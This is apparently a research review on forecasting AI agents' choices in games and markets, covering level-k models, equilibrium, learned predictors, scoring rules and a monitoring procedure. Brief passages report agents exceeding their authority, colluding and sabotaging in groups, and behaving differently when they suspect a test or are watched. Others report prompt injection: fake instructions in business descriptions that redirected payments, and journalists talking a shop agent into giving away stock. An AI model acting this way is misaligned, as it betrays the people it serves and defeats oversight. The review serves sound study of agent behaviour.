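| Agent's choices | 0 | 1 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Level-k forecast | 1% | 1% | 1% | 21% | 51% | 21% | 1% |
| Equilibrium forecast | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Uniform forecast | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The 40 choices of 18 add 40 × ln 0.51 = −26.9 to the level-k total and 40 × ln 0.15 = −75.9 to the equilibrium total. Adding the contributions from the other numbers in the same way and dividing each total by 100 gives average scores of −1.66 for level-k, −1.89 for equilibrium and −2.30 for the uniform forecast.

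Level-k scores best, but over 40% of its total loss comes from the 15 choices outside the three numbers it gives the most probability. Most of those choices are 16s, which the model would have given more probability if it had included a small share of level-4 play.

The gap between −1.66 and −1.89 means that the level-k forecast assigned these 100 choices together about ten billion times the probability that the equilibrium forecast did. That is still weak evidence for level-k in general, because all the choices come from one agent in one game.

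If the agent had named 14 even once, the equilibrium forecast would have scored minus infinity, since it gave that number no chance. The forecaster can prevent this by mixing a little uniform play, perhaps 5%, into every forecast beforehand. Another option is a different score. d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, set out conditions that a good measure should meet, found that many common measures fail them, and recommended the squared L2 error:

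squared error = sum over all actions of (observed share − forecast probability)²

This can never exceed 2, so a single surprise can't ruin a forecast.

### Completeness

A score of −1.66 doesn't show how much room there is for improvement. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, give the example of a predictor that is right 55% of the time, which would be excellent for stock prices and terrible for the movements of planets. They therefore place a model's error on a scale between a naive forecast and the best achievable one:

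completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

With the uniform forecast as the naive one, and the agent's actual frequencies as the best achievable, the example gives:

| | Log score | Completeness | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −2.30 | 0% | 0.174 | 0% |
| Equilibrium | −1.89 | 47% | 0.155 | 11% |
| Level-k | −1.66 | 74% | 0.023 | 87% |
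| Actual frequencies | −1.44 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The ranking is the same under both scores, but equilibrium looks respectable under the log score and nearly useless under squared error. Squared error directly penalises the 25% that equilibrium puts on 15, a number the agent named once. The log score penalises it only because it leaves less probability for the other numbers the agent named. The forecaster should therefore choose the score in advance too.

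Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error by table lookup, which predicts play in each game from other observations of the same game. This needs many observations per game, which are hard to collect from people but easy to collect from an AI agent that the forecaster can restart. The lookup should predict one part of the data from another. The frequencies in the example are scored on the same 100 choices they were calculated from, so they score slightly better than any real forecast could.

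Completeness also depends on which games are in the test, and a researcher could raise it by choosing games that suit the model. It varies widely even among established theories. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, while the best model they tested of how people imitate random sequences was 24% complete.

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) distinguishes fitted completeness from probabilistic completeness. Fitted completeness scores a theory using the parameter values that best match the data. Probabilistic completeness scores the whole range of predictions the theory allows, so a theory that also allows many bad predictions scores lower. In the example, refitting the level shares to the agent's 100 choices would raise the log-score completeness of level-k from 74% to 80%. The forecaster could not have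 known those shares beforehand, so 74% is the fairer figure.

### The record on people

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five models on human play, and quantal level-k predicted it best. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* reports that they later settled on quantal cognitive hierarchy, the noisy version of cognitive hierarchy. Equilibrium often predicted people's actions poorly.

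*Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior* (Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) introduced a neural network that predicts players' choices from a payoff table of any size. It predicted human play significantly better than the best earlier model, which relied on expert-designed features.

The results still partly support level-k. The network, now called GameNet, can add steps of strategic reasoning to a level-0 rule that it learns from data. Its predictions were about as good with the restricted level-0 rule from *ElementaryNet*, which can't represent reasoning about opponents.

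Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, trained a deep network on a much larger set of human choices, and it also predicted better than the leading theories. They then used it to build an interpretable model that predicts almost as well. In that model, how well people respond and how far they reason about others depend on the game's complexity, which a single fixed level per person would not capture.

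The pattern is similar in repeated games. *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* (Kolumbus and Noti, 2019) found that neural networks predicted people's moves in unseen games better than established behavioural models. When the networks saw only a few earlier moves, they needed information about the payoffs to predict well. A forecaster who has just met an AI agent has also seen few of its moves, and so probably needs payoff information too.

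### Equilibrium as a forecast for AI agents

Equilibrium could predict AI agents better than it predicts people, since a capable model may be able to calculate it. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, collected 826,990 decisions from 25 models in 38 games, some against other models and some against programs with fixed strategies. The models behaved like one another in competitive games and in coordination games. Their scores for strategic depth ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, with a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.11. The coefficient for coordination was 0.06.

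Affonso concludes that the models approximate theoretical benchmarks in these games. But a low coefficient of variation shows only that the models behave alike, and they could all deviate from equilibrium in the same way. The study describes average behaviour and doesn't score how well equilibrium predicts individual choices.

Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of this gap could come from the opponents, because the frontier models, such as Opus, played only against programs, while the smaller models also played one another. But opponents can't explain all of it, because even right after an opponent cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Opus 4.6.

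Most of the cooperation games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the length. In a prisoner's dilemma of known length, the equilibrium is to defect in every round. This is a good forecast for GPT-5 Nano. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds, stayed above 54% through round 9 and never cooperated in round 10. The equilibrium forecast was therefore right only for its last round. The forecast was wrong throughout for Opus 4.6, which still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round.

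A forecast based only on the opponent's previous move would do much better for Opus 4.6, which cooperated 92.8% of the time after the opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the opponent defected. If those rates held in new games, the forecast would score between −0.18 and −0.26 per choice, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 forecast. The frontier models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so their rates are less precise than those of the smaller models.

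How often a model cooperates is a poor guide to how often its next version will. The cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations of Google's Flash models. Equilibrium gives the same forecast for every version, so it can't predict these changes either.

Equilibrium also does badly in games without familiar names. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of four open models on 48 randomly generated two-action games, with the actions labelled Circle and Square. The table shows how often a model's choice frequencies came within 0.1 of an exact equilibrium:

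| | Sampling at temperature 0.7 | Always taking the top-scoring token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | 42% | 54% |
| Qwen-32B | 17% | 27% |
| Llama-8B | 8% | 46% |
| Llama-70B | 0% | 4% |

This test is strict. An agent that should always choose Circle and does so 85% of the time would fail it, although equilibrium would still be a useful forecast of its choices. Even so, results differ too much between models for equilibrium to serve as a general forecast, and the larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one.

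The same experiment shows why forecasters should not rely on famous games. Three of the models cooperated every time in the named prisoner's dilemma but only 0% to 39% of the time in the six random games with a similar conflict.

### A simple average as a rival

Equilibrium and quantal response forecasts should also predict an agent's play better than the agent's own average does. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested this with a bluffing game. Each of two players receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and chooses the lowest claim they will challenge. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points. A player caught bluffing loses 4, and an honest player who is challenged gains 2.

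In the calculated equilibrium, players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest, so the bluffing rate among players with a 3 or lower is two thirds. The models' rates ranged from 11% to 73%. A forecast that used each model's own bluffing rate predicted held-out choices at least as well as every equilibrium and quantal response candidate. The equilibrium forecast did as well only when a model's rate happened to be close to the equilibrium rate.

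Pechon-Elkins and Chun did not include level-k among the candidates, although it gives a clear forecast here. Suppose level 0 picks claims and challenge thresholds at random. A level-1 player never bluffs, because the chance of a challenge is too high. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent to claim honestly and to challenge every claim above 1, so it neither challenges nor bluffs. A level-3 player expects no challenges and always claims 6. Frequent bluffs of 3 or 4 would count against levels 1 to 3. The transcripts are public, so researchers could score this forecast without a new experiment.

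But an agent's average depends on the prompt. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded the game in more formal language, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed at 59%. A forecast for GPT-4o-mini based on its old average would have been far too low.

In the study, some models used up their token limit before answering, and the software silently replaced the empty answers with fixed actions. In an auction, the replacement was the equilibrium bid. It made up 88.8% of the bids recorded for Kimi K2, which therefore appeared to play almost perfectly. Forecasters should check the recorded actions against the agent's raw output before scoring any forecast.

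### A learned predictor for unfamiliar agents

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests how well a learned predictor can forecast a previously unseen agent's decisions. The agents play two kinds of game, both with alternating offers and free-text messages. In bargaining, two agents divide a sum of money that can lose value with each round of delay. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller agree on a price, sometimes without knowing what the item is worth to the other.

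The training data came from 13 language models given the same prompt. The test agents were 91 competition entries by 34 student teams, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but with different prompts, control logic and fallback rules. The predictor therefore had to generalize from differences in models to differences in scaffolding. The 91 agents are not fully independent, because each team's revised entries count separately. The results for accepting or rejecting offers cover 72 agents in bargaining and 39 in negotiation.

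Each decision became a row in a table with four kinds of information:

- the state of the game, including the public payoffs, the round and the offers so far
- a numerical summary of the dialogue
- a marker showing which agent made the decision
- the internal state of a small language model, the "observer", that had read the game and the dialogue

The researchers discard the observer's own answer and keep only its internal state. TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tables, then makes the prediction from up to 3,000 training decisions and the new agent's earlier games. The researchers can add a new agent's data as extra rows without retraining TabPFN.

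Shapira and colleagues used AUC to score predictions of whether an agent would accept an offer. AUC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen accepted offer a higher chance of acceptance than a randomly chosen rejected one, so random guessing scores 0.5. They compared the predictor with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the agent's earlier games in its prompt and predicted the decision directly.

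| Earlier games observed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, learned predictor | 0.666 | 0.719 | 0.754 | 0.793 | 0.831 |
| Negotiation, learned predictor | 0.808 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.852 |
| Negotiation, direct prompting | 0.486 | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.713 | 0.785 |

After 16 games, the learned predictor led direct prompting by 6.1 points (hundredths of AUC) in bargaining and 6.7 in negotiation. Data from the agent's earlier games helped much more in bargaining than in negotiation, where the predictor was already fairly accurate without any. This may be because many of the negotiation games allowed only one round, which makes accepting any profitable offer the obvious choice.

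The comparison with prompting somewhat favors the predictor, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was given only the new agent's games, while the predictor also had data on the 13 training models. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also much weaker than today's best models, so the gap could be smaller with one of them.

The prompted model had more trouble predicting the size of the agent's next offer. In bargaining, it typically did worse than always guessing the average offer, even after 16 games. The learned predictor's typical error on a $10,000 split was $473 with the observer and $552 without it. In negotiation, the observer made no clear difference to predicted offers.

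Shapira and colleagues also removed one kind of information at a time. These are the AUC scores after 16 games, with the same observer model throughout:

| | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| All information | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| Without the observer | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Without the dialogue summary | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| Without the agent marker | 0.779 | 0.817 |
| Without the state of the game | 0.778 | 0.615 |

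The state of the game mattered most, especially in negotiation, where using it alone scored 0.827, the same as using all the inputs together. In bargaining, knowing which agent made each decision mattered almost as much. The observer's internal state was also far more useful than its answer, which was little better than guessing in bargaining and slightly worse than guessing in negotiation.

Shapira and colleagues did not test level-k, equilibrium or any other model of strategic reasoning, so their results can't show that a learned predictor beats level-k. AUC measures only how well the predictor ranks decisions. Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged but could greatly worsen the log score, so a forecaster who needs probabilities would have to check them separately.

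### What each method needs and explains

| | What it needs | Forecasts for a new game | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Payoffs and a rule for choosing among equilibria | Yes | What players would do if their beliefs about one another were correct |
| Level-k | Payoffs, an anchor and an estimate of the level | Yes, if the level carries over | Why an agent stops short of equilibrium |
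| Agent's own average | Past choices with the same game and prompt | No | Nothing beyond the habit |
| Learned predictor | Records of many agents, and preferably some of the target agent | Only if the game resembles the training games | Which information helps, but not why |

Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right, because a flexible model may predict well whatever the agent does. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits artificial data. A model that fits real behaviour well but random behaviour badly has captured something specific about the players. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that machine-learning methods tend to be highly complete because they are flexible, while more restrictive models tend to be less complete.

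Restrictiveness matters less to a forecaster who only wants to predict an agent's next action, but a restrictive model can fail visibly. If level-k predicts 17 or 18 and the agent keeps naming 12, the forecaster learns that the model is wrong for this agent. A learned predictor would fit the 12s, and the forecaster might not notice that the agent was following a rule that will lead to different actions in the next game.

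### The missing comparison

No published study appears to score level-k, equilibrium and a learned predictor on the same held-out choices by AI agents. Wang and colleagues used rock-paper-scissors to score equilibrium, a learning model, a neural network and automatically discovered programs, but not level-k. Liu and colleagues fitted level-k and cognitive hierarchy to language models, but they held out no games and didn't compare these two models with other kinds.

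The test should use games the agents are unlikely to have memorised. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses cognitive hierarchy, with the average number of steps fixed at 1.5, as a benchmark for human play in new versions of the 11–20 game. Modest changes to the wording of the rules produced widely different forecasts. Researchers could generate many such versions and keep those for which level-k and equilibrium forecasts differ most.

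The agents should come from several developers and have different scaffolding. For each agent, every method should receive the same 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 earlier games and then forecast the agent's play in games the method has not seen. The methods should include uniform play, the agent's own average where the actions are comparable, equilibrium, quantal response, level-k with noise, a learned predictor and direct prompting of a current model. Researchers should also test the learned predictor with the level-k forecast as an extra input. If that improves its score, level-k contains useful information that the predictor had not extracted from the payoffs.

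Running each agent many times from the same starting point would show the best score a forecast could achieve. Researchers can do this even in negotiations, where no two conversations are alike, by restarting the agent from the same transcript and recording how often it accepts.

The comparison is more reliable when it covers more games. Suppose level-k beats equilibrium by an average of 0.23 per choice, as in the worked example, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across games. Researchers would then need about 37 games for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

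Level-k is most likely to outperform a learned predictor when the game is new and the forecaster has seen little of the agent's play, because it can use the payoffs without a large training set. The learned predictor should improve with each observed game. In practice, the test would show how many observed games the learned predictor needs before it forecasts better than level-k.

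## From test games to deployed agents

An outside forecaster may not know a deployed agent's payoffs, available actions or underlying model, all of which are specified in a laboratory game. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents already negotiate supplier contracts. A supplier facing such an agent sees only its messages and offers. The forecaster then has to apply a level estimated in the laboratory to a game they only partly know. Anything they have missed will cause prediction errors, and the pattern of those errors can help identify it.

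### Payoffs and instructions the forecaster can't see

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers shaped the agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat software without consulting the people they represented.

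Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the one all-Opus run that was real, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

The mean price across all the runs was $20.05. Anthropic estimated how the model and the owner's instructions affected the deals:

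| | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent is Opus, not Haiku | $2.68 more for the same item | 0.030 |
| Buyer's agent is Opus, not Haiku | $2.45 less for the same item | 0.015 |
| Seller asks for aggressive bargaining | 5.2 points more likely to sell | 0.43 |
| Buyer asks for aggressive bargaining | $0.56 more per item | 0.778 |

A level-k model could not have forecast these prices from the agents' levels alone. It would also have needed the lowest price each seller would take and the highest each buyer would pay, which people gave only in their interviews. The opening price is the natural choice for the model's anchor, but it depended on which AI model was selling. Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku opened at $40 for the same ruby and got $35. The opening prices therefore already differed by $20, two thirds of the final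 $30 gap, before any buyer replied.

An agent that reasons more deeply doesn't necessarily get a better deal. In one-round bargaining over a shared pool, for example, a level-2 player claims the same amount as a level-0 player.

The evidence on instructions is weaker than the table suggests. The p-value for aggressive buyers implies a 95% interval from paying about $3.30 less per item to paying $4.50 more, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers more than the stronger model did. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. A forecaster would have learned more from the asking price in the prompt than from the prompt's tone.

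Other research finds that owners influence their agents more. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's personality traits affected the instructions they gave their agents, and so how the agents negotiated. It adds that the agents often agreed on even splits, as people do. A forecaster who assumed that each agent would try to get as much money as possible would not have predicted those splits.

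Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how accurately agents represented their owners' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for them. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

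That 61% limits how accurate a forecast based on the owner's true preferences can be. Suppose an agent chooses between two of the ten books and always follows its own ranking. A forecaster who knows the owner's ranking and gives the book the owner prefers a 61% chance gets an average log score of −0.67, slightly better than the −0.69 from giving each book a 50% chance. Raising the 61% to 95% lowers the score to −1.20.

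Equilibrium forecasts have the same weakness. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents in supply-chain bargaining with an equilibrium that specifies when the two sides should agree, what kind of contract they should use, and how they should divide the gains. The comparison can show when an agent accepts a deal worse than no deal, but nobody can calculate the equilibrium without knowing the payoffs.

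An agent that pursues a goal the forecaster doesn't know about can look careless and get a low estimated level or λ. Restarting the agent several times from the same point, where possible, can help the forecaster tell the difference, because a careless agent will usually vary its choice, while an agent with a different goal will repeat it.

### Actions missing from the forecast

Test games also restrict what an agent can do. In PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talk a shopkeeping agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory. A level-k model could have forecast this only if its list of actions included gifts and it allowed for a customer's argument to change the agent's goal. A forecast limited to permitted actions would also have missed the more serious events reported in EconoTimes'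 *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026). The research organisations METR and Redwood Research separately estimated that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and roughly 700 were involved in a later attack on the company Hugging Face.

Even ordinary shopping involves choices that a payoff table leaves out. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market of restaurants and contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customer's gain is

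utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. If those items usually cost $20, the customer gains $40 − $18 = $22 from a suitable meal at $18 and loses $18 on an unsuitable one at the same price.

The agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and seldom chose the third. A level-k model that compares only the contents of proposals would predict an even split between identical ones. To predict the actual choices, it would also have to include the order in which proposals arrived and the agent's belief about offers still to come.

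An agent that expects no better proposal is right to stop waiting. Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of search position with three identical businesses, and if the competing proposals were identical too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. The result is therefore better evidence that agents habitually take the first proposal than that they are mistaken to do so.

Longer search results more clearly hurt customers. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, their total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. A forecaster would have needed to predict which ones. That depends on how an agent interprets short descriptions, which its level does not measure.

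Some businesses in the simulation put false claims or fake instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these. Fake instructions often got GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the dishonest business. Level-k treats an agent's payoffs as fixed, so it can't represent an opponent who changes the agent's goal by sending it text.

Honest wording can affect results too. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents got better outcomes in an international AI negotiation competition. A model that considers only the offers would not distinguish a friendly offer from a curt one with the same terms.

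The simulated businesses did not learn from experience. A real business that noticed that agents prefer the first proposal they receive could reply immediately and raise its price. Any suitable offer below twice the average price would still leave the customer better off than buying nothing, so an agent might accept it. A forecast fitted to data from before businesses adapted would overstate how well customers do afterwards.

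The forecaster can allow for unlisted actions by sorting messages into a few categories, such as acceptance, rejection and counter-offer, and reserving perhaps 5% of the probability for anything else. If 20% of messages then fall outside the listed categories, the forecaster has probably described the wrong game, and changing the level assigned to the agent won't fix the forecast.

### Scaffolding and model updates

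Agents that share a model can still behave differently if their scaffolding differs, as Shapira and colleagues found with 91 competition entries. Outsiders usually can't see the scaffolding.

Changing the control code can change an agent's results even when its reasoning stays the same. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shared resources such as a budget or a group food order. In all four test environments, groups did worse when each simulated user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. For food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the agents again. A forecast based only on the agents' levels would have predicted the same failure rate with and without the block.

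Some failures have little to do with strategy. In the simulated market, Qwen3-14B sometimes stopped before paying or bought far too much without comparing businesses. A level-k fit would classify this behavior as level-0 play, but a small fix to the scaffolding could eliminate it.

Replacing the model can also change an agent's behaviour. In Project Deal, swapping Haiku for Opus changed prices by about an eighth of the mean, although the owners and their instructions stayed the same. Affonso found much larger changes in cooperation between successive versions of some models. An update will often appear in the record as a sudden change, on a particular date, in the choices of every agent that uses the model.

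Developers release models faster than researchers publish tests of them. Latent Space's *Claude Code’s Next Era* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Opus 5 in July, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in August, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 by the end of September. The experiments on strategic play by Zhang and Sarkar, Affonso, and Sobotka and colleagues used older models. Among the newest from each developer were:

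| Developer | Model | What the experiment measured |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Responses to opponents at known levels |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek v4 Pro | Responses to opponents at known levels |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 27B | Responses to opponents at known levels |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Cooperation and strategic depth |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 mini | Payoff lost by not acting on beliefs |

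There appears to be no published level estimate for any Claude model released since June 2026. The Google and OpenAI models in the table are also well behind those companies' current best. Predicting how an agent that runs on a current model will act therefore requires new data, and the published levels are only a rough starting point.

### When an agent suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it thinks researchers are testing it. Suppose an agent cooperates 90% of the time when it suspects a test and 50% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of laboratory runs but only 10% of deployed ones, its cooperation rates are

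laboratory: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

deployment: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%

More laboratory runs would make the 82% more precise but no closer to 54%. Held-out laboratory games wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the agent would suspect a test in those too. The forecast would start to fail as soon as the agent was deployed, even with the same model and prompt.

Models already change their play according to what the prompt tells them about their opponent. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that agents also negotiate differently when their owner is present. If the owner watches the trial runs and then leaves the agent to work alone, the trials may be a poor guide to how it will act, much as they may be if the agent suspects a test.

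Project Deal suggests a way to reduce the difference between tests and real use. Anthropic ran one real market alongside three simulated ones, with prompts drawn from the same interviews, so the agents probably had little basis for treating the real market differently. The real market produced 186 deals, and the simulated ones averaged about 199. A forecaster could similarly mix test cases into an agent's normal work, using the same format and tools, where this is safe and the agent's operator agrees.

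### Many copies of one model

Many deployed agents may share a model, so a forecaster who misjudges one of them can misjudge them all. Suppose a seller expects each of 1,000 buying agents to accept an offer with probability 60%. If each agent decides independently, the seller can expect between about 570 and 630 sales. But if all the agents follow the same rule, and the seller is 60% confident that this rule accepts the offer, the seller will make either 1,000 sales or none. The seller's risk is very different in the two cases, even though the forecast for each agent is the same.

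Most real cases lie between these extremes. If the forecast errors for any two agents have correlation ρ, then n agents provide about as much information about the average error as this number of independent agents:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If the choices of 1,000 agents have a correlation of only 0.1, their average is about as uncertain as the average of 10 independent choices. A forecaster who treated all 1,000 choices as independent would be far too confident in the average.

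Identical agents can also affect one another. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), experiments on groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. Anthropic warns that quirks that are harmless in one agent might combine into unwanted results across a group. For example, if every buyer's agent takes the first proposal it receives, slower businesses lose all their customers at once.

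Testing one agent against a fixed opponent can't reveal these effects. Paliskara and colleagues also saw agents stall as teams grew, so the forecaster should test groups close to the size expected in deployment.

### When the designer sets the level

A level is easier to use when a designer builds it into the agent. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a series of prompts. The model first predicts each opponent's move from the game and that opponent's past moves. It then predicts again, now also using the predicted moves of that opponent's own opponents, and repeats this step up to a chosen depth K. The model then chooses its own move in response to the last set of predictions.

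The numbering starts at K = 1, which means choosing without anticipating anyone else. K = 3 means two steps of reasoning about others, or level 2 in the usual numbering. With K = 3 prompts, the model's measured depth rose from 0.25 to 1.89, close to the requested two steps.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with K = 2 in a ten-round game where five players guess 80% of the average. These are its win rates per round under three kinds of prompt, averaged over seven types of opponent:

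| Prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ask for a number directly | 16% |
| Predict the others' moves, then choose | 40% |
| K-Level Reasoning | 65% |

K-Level Reasoning's advantage depended on its opponents. It won 82% of rounds against agents with the direct prompt and 52% against agents using the same method.

The designer knows K and can change it if the agent performs badly. An outsider who sees a guess of 32 can't tell whether the agent took two steps from 50 or one step from 40. Even knowing K wouldn't be enough to predict the agent's action with certainty, because a language model generates each step, and its answer may not be the exact best response.

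An outsider has some basis for guessing K, because the number of model calls rises quickly with it. With five players, the published procedure calls the model 5 times for K = 2, 21 times for K = 3 and 85 times for K = 4. A designer who needs quick decisions in a large group will probably keep K low.

Driving planners instead use levels to speed up their search. In *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) plan routes for automated vehicles at a junction without traffic lights. Eight vehicles with 15 possible manoeuvres each have about 2.6 billion combinations at every time step, too many to search quickly.

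The planner simplifies the problem by assigning each vehicle to level 1 or 2, based on the surrounding traffic and possible conflicts. Level 0 is a cautious starting path, planned as if other vehicles keep a constant velocity. A level-1 vehicle plans around the others' level-0 paths, and a level-2 vehicle anticipates what level-1 vehicles will do.

A simplified case with two cars shows why this can help. Suppose a level-0 car waits. A level-1 car's best response is to go, and a level-2 car's best response to that is to wait, so a level-1 car and a level-2 car pass smoothly. Two level-1 cars would both go, although Lin and colleagues' planner also rules out paths that it predicts will cause a collision.

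A designer who controls every vehicle can make each one reason at its assigned level, but a human driver or a car running another company's software has no reason to follow the assignment. An outside forecaster has to infer each vehicle's level from its movements. That level can change with the traffic, so an estimate made on a quiet road may be wrong at a busy junction.

### Monitoring a forecast and withdrawing it

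For an agent whose level nobody has set, the forecaster has to keep checking whether the estimate still holds. A simple procedure is:

1. **Record the conditions.** Before deployment, write down the forecast probabilities, including a share for unlisted actions, together with everything known about the model version, prompt, tools, reasoning budget and opponents. Choose a simple rival forecast as well, such as the agent's past average.
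2. **Score every decision.** After each one, add ln(rival's probability ÷ forecast's probability) for the action the agent took to a running total. Fix both probabilities before the agent acts. When many copies face the same decision, count them as one observation unless tests show that their choices are independent.
3. **Withdraw the forecast if the total reaches 3.0.** The rival has then given the observed actions about 20 times as much probability as the forecast has. If the forecast is correct, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.
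4. **Suspend it immediately after a known change.** A new model version, prompt, tool or type of opponent is reason enough, even if the score is still good. So is a run of actions outside the list.
5. **Test again before restoring it.** Use the rival forecast in the meantime, and fit the new forecast only to choices made under the new conditions.

For example, suppose a forecast gives an agent an 80% chance of accepting each offer, the rival gives 50%, and the agent accepts half the time. Each rejection adds 0.92 to the total and each acceptance subtracts 0.47, so the total rises by about 0.22 per decision on average. The forecaster would typically withdraw the forecast after about 15 decisions.
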